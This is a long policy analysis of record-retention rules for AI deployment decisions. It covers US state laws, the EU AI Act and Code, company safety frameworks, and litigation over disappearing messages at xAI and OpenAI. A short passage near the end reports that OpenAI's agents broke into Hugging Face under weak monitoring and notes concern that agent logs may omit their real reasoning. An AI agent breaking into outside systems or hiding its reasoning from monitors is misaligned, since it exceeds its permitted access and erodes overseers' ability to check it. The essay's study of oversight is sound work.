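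California law also puts some limits on phone checks. Section 980 of the Labor Code restricts employers' demands for access to personal social media, a term it defines broadly enough to include text messages. But it exempts material the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of employee misconduct. A suspected leak could easily qualify, so the protection is weakest in the kind of investigation OpenAI carried out.

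Federal trade secrets law offers narrower protection. An employee may disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. That provision would not protect a researcher who thought a new model design was dangerous but legal, even if they took their concerns to a regulator.

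## The case for documenting the decision instead of the conversation

Under a fourth view, a company would leave ordinary messages alone and keep a complete account of each deployment decision. Staff could chat on a tool with whatever deletion timer the company allows, but nobody could release a model, open it to more customers or weaken one of its filters until a named person had signed an account explaining the choice. The appeal is that a company with a full explanation of a release on file has little reason to search its employees' phones for one.

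Securities law already contains a small version of this, in the duty on investment advisers to record their reasons for approving certain staff investments.

### What advocates expect from a decision file

A decision file could save an investigator a lot of time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people work on a release for 30 working days and each sends 50 messages a day. An investigator who reads 300 messages an hour would need 100 hours to read all 30,000, but could read a 40-page decision file in an afternoon. Search software would shorten the 100 hours considerably, but the investigator would still have to work out what messages like "fine, let's do the second one" meant.

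The company does more of the work instead. If a file takes 60 hours to prepare and the company makes 50 decisions a year that need one, its staff will spend 3,000 hours a year on them, which is less than the work of two full-time employees. A frontier developer can spare that much staff time, and it already has to write much of the content under its safety framework. The burden would be harder to justify if every small change to a filter needed a full file.

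Advocates can also point out that a duty to write down the reasons for a decision applies even if people argued about it in a corridor, where nothing was archived. An executive's signature on a file with the test report attached is also fairly good evidence that the executive knew what the tests had found.

A file that documents a deployment decision leaves out most of the personal information that makes a message archive intrusive, such as who is ill or looking for another job. It needn't reveal who used an anonymous reporting line, and it gives the company no reason to inspect personal phones. The file would be valuable to a thief because it lists a model's weaknesses, but a company can secure 50 files more easily than a million messages.

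The case for documenting the decision depends on the file being complete. The new AI laws mostly don't cover messages, as advocates of this approach want, but the American ones require much less than a complete file.

### New York drops its longest retention duties

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had the most demanding record-keeping rules of any state AI law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would pass later. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

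Under the December version, a developer had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for the life of the deployment plus five years, the National Law Review reported. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate also required the developer to keep a dated record of every revision to the protocol. The developer had to record its tests and their results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure, and keep those records for the same period. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required.

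Lawyers disagreed about what else Hochul had signed. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists both the duty to keep test records and an annual independent audit. But it cites print A of the bill, while the later amendment identifies the signed version as print B. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says lawmakers had already removed the audit, so Kilpatrick was probably wrong to include it.

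The amendment removed the duties to keep the protocol and the test records. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the whole article and replaces it with one that has a single retention duty. A developer that redacts information from a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted information for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same five-year period.

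The difference in time can be substantial. Suppose a developer publishes a document in January 2027 and withdraws the model in January 2030. Under the original rule, the developer would have kept the unredacted protocol until January 2035. Under the amended rule, it could delete the redacted passages in January 2032, if the five years run from publication. (The text doesn't specify when they start.)

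The narrower scope of the retention duty is a bigger loss than the shorter period. Suppose evaluators find that a safeguard failed in 3 of 20 trials. If the developer includes that figure in its public report and then redacts it for security reasons, it must keep the figure for five years, but if the figure was never in the report, the retention duty doesn't apply. A developer could realistically omit it, because the law requires only a summary of the results in the report. This gives a developer that wants to keep as little as possible a reason to leave details out of its first draft.

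The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The earlier penalties applied to a developer that broke any of the retention duties. The amended ones apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer can be penalised for failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a false statement about its risks, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework, but not for failing to keep unredacted information.

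Even so, a developer can make a retention promise enforceable by putting it in its framework. Large developers must publish a framework that describes in detail how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. If a developer wrote there that it would keep its decision records for ten years and then deleted them after one, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But a developer worried about the penalty can leave the promise out.

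The amended law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules. The office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, but the law doesn't mention extra retention duties. If the office required a company to report how it reached a decision, the company would at least have to write the account once, and the office would have a copy.

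### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 contains the same five-year rule for redacted information, according to a table in Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. It has the same gap, since a developer that redacts nothing has nothing to keep under the rule. Gluck notes that neither state explicitly requires developers to run any particular test. A rule about test records wouldn't help much if the company had skipped the test.

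Both states get their own copies of some records. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, and they can't later delete the state's copy. That summary might be the most durable record of a decision to use a model internally, although it would cover the risk and not necessarily the argument about whether to accept it.

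Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the state as the third to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin on 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties. The report must explain any material departure from those duties and the rationale for it. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls and describes the information behind the findings, and the lead auditor signs the report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as "a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". It must keep information that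 it redacts from other published documents for five years.

The word "a" makes that rule ambiguous. An annual audit covers a whole company, which may have several models in use, and the Act doesn't specify which model's withdrawal starts the five years. A cautious developer would start counting only after it had withdrawn every model the report covered.

Illinois comes closer than California or New York to giving an outsider access to internal messages. Its auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might include a chat thread about whether executives had read a risk assessment. But the audit provisions don't require the developer to keep the thread until an auditor asks for it. If a company's chat tool deletes messages after 90 days and the auditor arrives at the end of the year, only about a quarter of the year's messages will be left.

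To protect trade secrets or security, the developer may also stop the auditor from copying materials or taking notes. The auditor's report could then be the only lasting evidence of what the auditor saw. A signed file for each deployment decision would make the auditor's job much easier, but Illinois doesn't require one.

### The ten-year periods in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must cover how the company trained and tested the model and why it made its main design choices. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, must also describe their evaluations and the results. These requirements do not include an explanation of why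 the company decided to release the model.

The Act sets a ten-year retention period for this documentation only indirectly, through a rule for companies based outside the EU. These companies must appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. A separate ten-year rule applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as certain hiring tools, but not to general-purpose models as such.

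The EU's Code of Practice gives more detail. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the Code's chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the extra documentation for models with systemic risk to Measure 10.1 of a separate safety chapter.

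Measure 10.1 in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company that signs the Code to keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The company must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and mitigation, so that it can show the AI Office that it followed the chapter. If the only record of such a decision were a chat thread, the company would have to save the thread or write the decision down somewhere else.

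The Code also comes closest to requiring a decision memo. Its signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, in which they justify accepting its systemic risks and describe how they decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. A later investigator can then find the company's official account of the decision in the regulator's files, but the Code doesn't require the company to attach the messages behind it.

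Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by requesting information. It could ask for any messages the company still had that were needed to check compliance. By then, a self-deleting chat about a spring release might have been gone for months.

### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill proposed in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would give assessors much earlier access. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the strictest duties would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over the preceding 36 months. Each would have to hire a federally licensed assessor to examine its risk management continuously, with access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time".

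Continuous access partly makes up for short retention periods. An assessor who asks for a chat on day 30 can read it even if the company's software will delete it on day 90. But the assessor has to know what to ask for, and in the first month after a release there may be no sign that anything went wrong. The summary gives the assessor a right to see records but mentions no minimum period for the developer to keep them.

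The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A clear decision file would help officials meet that deadline, because they might still be sorting through raw messages when the order expired.

However, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on frontier developers in several areas, including transparency and independent audits. According to the summary, the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed it in that form, Illinois might lose its rule on keeping audit reports, and the summary doesn't mention a replacement.

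| Instrument | What the developer must keep | Minimum retention period | Who may see it | Are internal messages covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Unredacted safety protocol and revisions; test records | Deployment plus 5 years | State officials could request the protocol | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No specific right of access | No |
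| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | No specific right of access | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit report; redacted information | Deployment plus 5 years for the report; 5 years for redacted information | Auditor; officials may request the report with redactions | No duty to keep them, but an auditor may request necessary materials |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | 10 years for the copy held by a non-EU company's representative | AI Office and national authorities | Not specifically |
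| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Model, evaluation and safety documentation; a trail of key decisions | At least 10 years for the technical documentation | AI Office | Not specifically, but some may be needed as evidence of key decisions |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No retention duty in the sponsor's summary | None given | Licensed assessors, at any time | Not specifically, but "records" may include them |

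### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Company frameworks fill some of the gap, because they describe the people and documents involved in a decision in more detail than the statutes do. At OpenAI, for example, employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations, with limits on very sensitive information. An engineer could use that summary to check whether a worrying result had reached the people in charge.

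Anthropic has the better arrangement for dissent, because internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with the report. OpenAI's record of its advisory group's reasoning could include a minority view, but the framework doesn't specifically require one.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* rely on a safety case. When a model reaches a capability level that could cause severe harm, the company must argue that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must find that argument adequate before general release. The framework is less detailed than Anthropic's policy about what happens to objections from outside that body.

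| Company | Main decision document | Who approves | Provision for dissent | Retention period for the decision record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal feedback goes to the board and the trust | None given |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Capabilities Report and, if needed, Safeguards Report | Chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | Advisory group's reasoning; no specific provision for minority views | None given |
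| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Safety case | Corporate governance body | None specific | None given |

The missing retention periods weaken the other promises. Read literally, OpenAI's promise to document its advisory group's reasoning would let the company write a careful account and delete it a month later. That is unlikely, since OpenAI would want the account for its own use. But specifying how many years to keep it would be easy, and could make the promise enforceable in New York or California if the company used the document containing the promise as its legal framework.

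The nonprofit METR (2025) published an outline of a safety framework, based partly on the EU Code, that has a place for such a number. Its transparency section has separate headings for record keeping and public documentation. This is sensible because a company can keep an internal record for ten years without publishing any of it.

### When the memo leaves out the reason

The main objection to these documents is that people often decide first and come up with reasons afterwards. By the time somebody writes the memo, the company may have already told customers the launch date. The author then has to explain a decision that nobody intends to reopen, and can leave out the influence of a rival's launch without writing anything false.

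The memo in the invented case at the start, for example, called the safeguards adequate. That is a matter of judgement, so the executive who wrote it could have signed it in good conscience. A signature would have identified who was responsible for the memo, but it wouldn't have restored the record of the failed trials or the plan to retest.

Not retaining messages may even make memos less reliable, because an executive has more reason to write an honest account if somebody might later compare it with the messages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hiding a failed test is worth $10 million to a company. If the omission has a 40 per cent chance of coming out, a penalty above $25 million makes hiding the test unprofitable on average. If the messages are gone and the chance falls to 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million,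 and it isn't clear that a misleading internal memo would count as a false statement under the law.

Advocates of decision files can reply that this objection applies to signed documents with no set structure. A better form would have required fields for failed tests, objections, rejected alternatives, outside pressures and any conditions on the release. An executive who wanted to hide something would then have to give a false answer, which is riskier than leaving it out, though how much riskier depends on whether anyone can check the answer.

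| Left out of the invented memo | Field that would ask for it | How someone could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures in 20 trials | All relevant test results, with the original data attached | Compare it with the test system's logs |
| The evaluator's warning | Objections, in the objector's own words | Ask the evaluator |
| The plan to retest | Conditions, each with a deadline and a responsible person | See whether the retest took place |
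| A rival's launch date, if it mattered | Commercial pressures on the timing | Difficult without messages or a candid witness |

The first row relies mostly on attached evidence. If the author chooses which results to attach, the selection may be as flattering as the memo. The company could avoid this by having its test system automatically attach every result for that version of the model. The record would still not cover tests nobody ran, and it would miss a damaging result if an evaluator ran the trial on a slightly different version.

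Named dissent helps only if people are willing to put their names to it, and the Federal Reserve transcripts suggest that some won't be. One remedy is to require every reviewer to say whether they support the release and why. Saying no would then be part of the job, and reviewers couldn't avoid the question by staying silent. Objectors should also write their own entries, since a project manager might turn "this isn't ready" into "the team discussed remaining concerns".

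Some objections would still disappear before anyone filled in the form. If a manager talks an engineer out of an objection on Tuesday, the engineer may sincerely support the release on Thursday. The file would then show unanimous support, and only the earlier messages could show whether the manager had used a good technical argument or a reminder about the deadline.

When the record is completed matters almost as much as which fields it contains. A company could refuse to start a release until the file was complete, and allow later corrections only as dated additions. OpenAI and Anthropic already prepare their main reports before the final decision, so it would be unfair to call them excuses written afterwards. The record is weakest at the last step, when a chief executive accepts or rejects the advice. If the chief executive overrules an objection, a short statement of the reasons, signed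 before the release, would add more to the record than another 20 pages on the test results.

With those additions, a decision file would probably show what the company knew and who objected better than an archive would, because it puts the evidence and the objections in one place. It is much worse at showing motive. If the chief executive writes that a rival's launch did not influence the date, an investigator who doubts this will still want to read the messages.

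## What is known about vanishing messages at AI developers

The four views on retention depend partly on a guess about what the messages contain. If executives mostly use self-deleting chats to explain why they are releasing a model, a decision file will often be a poor substitute for those chats. Capturing everyone's messages would be expensive and add very little information if the reasons are already in test reports and signed papers.

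Public evidence about vanishing messages at AI developers is scarce, and most of it comes from companies that are suing one another. A court finding deserves the most weight because a judge has usually heard both sides. A witness who makes a sworn statement risks prosecution for lying but may have seen only part of what happened. An allegation in a legal brief is one party's version, and a press report depends on sources whom readers often can't identify.

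### The former finance chief of xAI

The most detailed evidence concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On 25 August 2025, xAI and Musk's social media company, X Corp., sued Apple and OpenAI over a deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They claimed the deal was exclusive and kept out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. OpenAI asked the plaintiffs for internal documents to test those claims.

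On 2 February 2026, OpenAI told the federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, that the only nonpublic documents it had received were a handful of corporate policies. It said it had received no emails, texts, Signal messages or messages sent on XChat, X's encrypted messaging service. In the same brief, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically and intentionally destroying evidence.

OpenAI supported the accusation with a sworn declaration from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to 25 July 2025. He said that disappearing messages were "the default way to communicate within the company" and that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal. Musk later began telling employees to switch to XChat, which can also delete messages automatically. The witness added that xAI used email much less than any other company he had worked for in a 25-year career.

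He witnessed his own conversations directly but can only infer what Musk was thinking, so his statements about the conversations are stronger evidence.

| What the witness swore | How he would know |
|---|---|
| He discussed business with Musk only on Signal and XChat, and Musk set the messages to delete within a week | He took part in the conversations |
| John Hering, an xAI investor and friend of Musk, told him to use disappearing messages as soon as he was hired | He received the instruction |
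| Many employees at all levels used Signal for work | He observed it |
| The more sensitive the information, the shorter the time for which executives could see it | Probably a mixture of observation and inference |
| Musk used short timers to ensure that messages were not preserved | He inferred it from his dealings with Musk |

He also didn't recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were suing OpenAI in a separate case throughout his time there. If his memory is right, xAI didn't tell a senior executive about a litigation hold, which is the easiest part of carrying one out.

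The witness now works for OpenAI, which filed his declaration and stands to gain from it. The declaration may be accurate, but his employment is a good reason to want the same facts from someone else. He also saw only about four months at one company.

OpenAI's lawyers went further than he did, concluding from his remark about shorter timers that employees were judging how damaging each message would be in litigation. But an executive who feared a leak to a competitor would set the timers the same way. His statement about Musk's purpose is closer to what OpenAI has to prove, although it is also consistent with Musk wanting to leave no copies that could be stolen.

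According to the brief, the finance chief's conversations covered xAI's strategy, financial performance and operations, and how Grok compared with rival products. OpenAI quotes nothing from him about safety tests, safeguards or the approval of a release. A finance chief may have no part in those approvals, so the lack of such quotes is weak evidence about whether other executives discussed them on Signal.

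xAI made at least one major deployment decision while he was at the company, the release of Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. If executives had argued about the release on Signal the day before, a one-week timer would have deleted the messages by 15 July. That possibility is a reason to ask them whether they had such an argument, though it isn't evidence that they did.

### xAI's answer

In November 2025 OpenAI asked xAI and X to admit that their executives and employees, including Musk, had used ephemeral messaging since June 2024 to discuss matters relevant to the case. The companies first objected that the request was irrelevant. In an amended answer on 31 December, they denied it on the basis that they weren't currently aware of any such communications.

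A company that never used disappearing messages could honestly give that answer. So could one that had sent thousands and now had none left to find. OpenAI argued that xAI and X should at least have said whom they asked, since Musk and the other senior executives would presumably remember whether they used Signal. (xAI and X marked the answer confidential, so the public has only OpenAI's description of it.)

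OpenAI wanted the judge to treat the answer as an admission. It also asked for an order that xAI, X and their executives stop using deletion timers for business, and for a neutral forensic inspector to investigate what had gone missing. It left open whether it would later seek an adverse inference or ask the judge to dismiss the case.

Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, which lists the legal news service's reports on the case up to 13 May 2026, includes no ruling on these requests. Law360 may have missed an order, and the parties may have settled part of the dispute privately. It is still safest to treat the declaration as untested sworn evidence and the spoliation charge as an allegation.

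OpenAI would have to show that xAI and X already had a duty to preserve the messages when they disappeared. OpenAI dates that duty from 10 June 2024, when it announced its deal with Apple and Musk attacked the deal online. But Musk threatened that day to ban Apple devices from his companies, which is weaker evidence of a coming lawsuit than a threat to sue would be. He announced "immediate legal action" in August 2025, after the finance chief had left. A message sent on the finance chief's last day with a one-week timer would have disappeared on 1 August, 24 days before the suit.

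The timing may help xAI less than it seems to, because a court could decide that the duty to preserve messages began well before August. A plaintiff chooses when to sue and has normally been planning the suit for a while. OpenAI also argues that the earlier suit against it had already created this duty. That argument is persuasive for messages relevant to the earlier suit, but not every message about Grok's finances would have been relevant.

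### What judges have decided about Musk's accounts

In 2022, in Twitter's suit over Musk's agreement to buy the company, a Delaware judge concluded that Musk's custodians had likely let relevant Signal messages auto-delete, and that those messages were "irretrievably lost". OpenAI quotes this finding in its brief, but the finding comes from a different dispute and predates xAI, which Musk launched in 2023.

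In September 2025 a federal court in California found that something had "likely gone significantly wrong" with the text messages Musk handed over in *Musk v. Altman*, his separate case against OpenAI, and criticised his lawyers for not being transparent. These criticisms don't establish that any texts were deleted, since a party can fail to hand over texts it still has.

The most recent decisions in Texas are about which accounts to search. OpenAI wanted xAI and X to search Musk's text and XChat accounts, as well as his email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, two other companies he runs. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray agreed in an order of 13 May (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). He relied on an earlier ruling that a company controls an account if an executive uses it for that company's business, and gave xAI and X until 3 June to produce what they found.

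The companies objected. According to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026), OpenAI responded on 29 May that it had so far received 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages. X and xAI replied that Musk was not a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate, MLex reported. They thought OpenAI should get the emails directly from Tesla and SpaceX, through a subpoena it had already served.

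Judge Mark Pittman, who is in charge of the case, upheld Ray's order in early June, according to MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk’s attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026). 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes his reasons. xAI's finance chief had sent company financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address, which Pittman thought was enough on its own to justify the order. He added that whether an account was personal was not decisive.

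Companies often argue that they don't control an executive's own phone. Pittman's reasoning is useful to anyone trying to obtain messages from one, because it depends on what the executive used the account for, regardless of who owns it. But a search can find only messages that still exist, and neither judge decided whether anyone at xAI had destroyed evidence.

The emails to SpaceX may also conflict with the declaration. The former finance chief swore that he discussed business with Musk exclusively on Signal and XChat, but the court had an email from an xAI finance chief to Musk about xAI business. Pittman, as quoted, doesn't identify which finance chief sent it. If OpenAI's witness sent it, "exclusively" was too strong. If his successor did, the email shows only that somebody at xAI later sent financial updates on a system that kept them.

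Some XChat messages may also have survived. At the May hearing, xAI and X told Ray that they were still working on producing XChats and texts, and he ordered them to finish by 3 June. The number of XChats they eventually handed over would be a good test of the declaration, because OpenAI should have received very few from before the suit if Musk's timers ran as the witness described.

### Where the Texas case stands

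The court may never decide whether xAI destroyed evidence. Apple left the case on 14 September 2026, when Musk's companies resolved their claims against it (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The terms are confidential. OpenAI asked to see them, but the court found them irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

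OpenAI has also asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that its deal with Apple isn't exclusive. Musk's companies answered on 21 October that a jury should decide whether the deal is exclusive, according to Koenig (2026) in *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*. If OpenAI wins this argument, it will no longer need a remedy for missing messages. The judges in two of the Google cases likewise imposed no sanctions because the government had won without them.

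If the judge refuses, the trial will begin on 15 March 2027. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Pittman told the parties to expect no more than three or four days. In an antitrust trial that short, jurors will probably hear little about deletion timers and even less about how xAI approves its models.

### Apple's allegation against OpenAI

OpenAI faces a similar accusation in Apple's trade secrets case, where Apple told a federal court on 31 August 2026 that OpenAI was actively destroying evidence. The claim centres on Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January and kept using his Apple-issued MacBook. OpenAI had only recently handed it over. According to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026), Apple's lawyers said the laptop contained evidence that Liu had sent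 an OpenAI colleague instructions for destroying evidence, and that she had confirmed she would comply.

In its filing on the same day, OpenAI responded mainly to the underlying claim of theft. It argued that Liu had opened Apple's documents to help people who still worked there, that the documents were irrelevant to his new job, and that Apple's own "sloppy procedures" were partly to blame. The report quotes no direct answer from OpenAI to the claim about destroyed evidence, but OpenAI may have had one. An OpenAI representative hadn't immediately responded to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026).

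This remains an allegation, but a fairly specific one, because Apple says it has a particular exchange on a particular laptop, which a court can read. It would be harder to prove that OpenAI, and not just two employees, was destroying evidence. Apple would need to show that managers knew or that the company failed to take reasonable steps. The dispute is also about hardware secrets, so it doesn't show how OpenAI decides to release a model.

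Surviving messages seem to have been useful to both companies. Apple relies on the exchange about destroying evidence, and OpenAI published text message excerpts to support its account of why Liu opened the files.

In *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the newspaper asked for direct messages that the companies' employees had sent on X. OpenAI argued that it didn't control them, citing section 980, a California law that limits employers' access to employees' personal social media. Magistrate Judge Wang granted the request in part, according to SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media*.

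That argument is in tension with OpenAI's later conduct. In Texas it argued that xAI and X had to search accounts belonging to an executive's other companies. In autumn 2026 it asked the three safety researchers it later fired to unlock their personal phones. The positions aren't strictly inconsistent, since section 980 has an exception for misconduct investigations and Musk's accounts were business accounts. But a developer that can inspect employees' phones when it suspects a leak will find it harder to persuade a court that it doesn't control the messages on them.

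### What *Musk v. Altman* revealed

The evidence in *Musk v. Altman* comes closest to the question of safety approvals. Musk sued over OpenAI's move towards a for-profit structure and lost on 18 May 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Infobae reported that the nine jurors took less than two hours to conclude that he had sued too late. The jury therefore didn't decide which witnesses were right about how OpenAI's leaders had behaved. Musk said he would appeal.

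One of those witnesses was Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman returned a few days later. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had used a form of disappearing email to send the board's independent directors a 52-page memo criticising Altman. He said he was worried it would leak.

The account of the disappearing email is good evidence because Sutskever, who sent it, gave it under oath. It is weaker evidence that disappearing messages destroy the record, since the memo survived and lawyers used a copy to question him. The memo was also about whether Altman should keep his job, which is a decision for a board but not a deployment decision.

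Part of the material Sutskever gave the directors did concern a safety approval. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go through the company's safety board. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that. Hagey writes that screenshots from Murati's Slack supported much of what Sutskever sent.

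If this is accurate, the messages showed that an executive had been given a reason for skipping the safety board's review, and that the reason was wrong. The board's formal files might have shown that it hadn't reviewed the model, but they probably wouldn't have shown either of those facts. If Altman and the lawyer had innocently misunderstood each other, the files wouldn't have shown that either.

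Hagey gives another example in which formal paperwork was enough to reveal a discrepancy, without anyone's private messages. Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documentation and found an approval for only one. A missing approval is easy to spot in a well-kept file, but Toner couldn't tell from the file whether Altman had been careless, misinformed or dishonest.

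Both stories, at least as Hagey tells them, are press accounts, and most of the people involved had taken sides. Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he got most of his screenshots from Murati. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's board hired to review the affair, reported in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not led the directors to remove Altman. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see how the firm weighed these episodes.

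In the GPT-4 Turbo example, the useful messages were on OpenAI's own Slack, and somebody had taken screenshots. This supports the idea that messages contain useful information about approvals, but it doesn't show that executives moved such discussions to Signal. It also suggests that a fairly ordinary retention period on a workplace tool would have preserved the exchange, without anyone having to search a personal phone.

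### Better logs for agents than for people

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR could examine logs of the agents' activity. A good log shows what an agent did and in what order, and may include what it wrote while working out the next step. Investigators can compare the log with the system the agent attacked, so they don't have to rely on anyone's memory of the incident.

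METR's investigation was limited, and the reasoning in an agent's logs may leave out what actually determined its behaviour. The dismissed researchers' concern about designs in which agents write down less of their reasoning is partly that such logs would become less useful. But the log should be far better evidence than an interview for questions such as which agent contacted which server first.

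Logs of the agents' actions cannot show why people had given them that much freedom. The best-known evidence about those reasons is the *New York Times* report that when two employees warned about poor monitoring, executives pointed to the launch schedule.

The exchange is much closer to a deployment decision than anything in the xAI declaration. It concerns safeguards for models in use inside the company, an objection to them, and a commercial reason for overriding the objection. If it took place in a meeting without minutes or in a chat that has expired, the newspaper's sources may be the best record left. The employees may also have misremembered what the executives said, and without a record the executives could not prove it.

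Developers have sensible reasons for this difference, since agents act quickly, can't be trusted yet, and have no personal messages to keep private. Still, if a company can replay an agent's every step but can't say who decided to run it without better monitoring, it lacks the information a board would most need.

### How much nobody has measured

The table sorts the main items by type of evidence and by whether they concern a deployment decision as defined at the start.

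| Item | Grade | Does it concern a deployment decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's custodians probably let Signal messages delete themselves (2022) | Court finding | No |
| xAI's leaders used Signal almost exclusively, with timers of a week or less | Sworn statement | Not directly |
| xAI destroyed evidence intentionally | Allegation | No |
| An OpenAI employee told a colleague to destroy evidence | Allegation | No |
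| Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email | Sworn statement | No |
| Slack messages contradicted a reason for skipping a safety review | Press report | Yes |
| OpenAI executives dismissed a warning about monitoring | Press report | Yes |

The stronger evidence is about other subjects, and the two items about deployment decisions are both press reports. Neither depends on a message known to have been deleted by a timer. So the claim that the real reasons for releasing models are in vanishing messages is plausible but unproven, and the xAI declaration does not prove it.

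The cases are also a biased sample. Litigants look for the most embarrassing conduct they can find, and they rarely sue over a release that a company approved carefully and recorded well. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, says disappearing messages are common throughout Silicon Valley. That may well be true, but he was defending his own use of them, and people may use them mostly for routine matters unrelated to company decisions.

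No public study seems to have counted how often a developer's messages contain a material reason or objection that its formal papers omit. An auditor could make a first estimate by taking a small random sample of past deployment decisions, reading the file for each one, and checking whether surviving messages added anything important. The SEC sampled bankers' phones in a similar way, but it tested whether business messages existed, not how much they added.

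An auditor would need a fairly large sample before a reassuring result meant much. Suppose the auditor examined 30 decisions and found none where the messages contained an important reason missing from the file. If *p* is the true share of decisions with a missing reason, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent, so the auditor could not rule out a rate nearly that high. At a company that makes 50 such decisions a year, almost five could still have an important reason missing from the file.

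An audit of old decisions would miss deleted messages, which matter most to this dispute. A better test would cover future decisions. A developer could spend six months archiving every message from the people involved, give only the auditor access, and ask the auditor to compare the messages with the finished decision files. Executives who knew about the test might behave better during those months or talk in person instead, so it would probably underestimate how much the files normally leave out.

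## What a retention rule for deployment decisions would have to settle

Until somebody compares a developer's messages with its decision files, lawmakers will have to write any retention rule without knowing how much the files omit. That is a reason to start with a fairly narrow rule and widen it if the comparison shows that the files omit a lot. Existing AI statutes leave most details open, so the proposals below without a citation are inferences from the evidence.

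### Which decisions and whose messages

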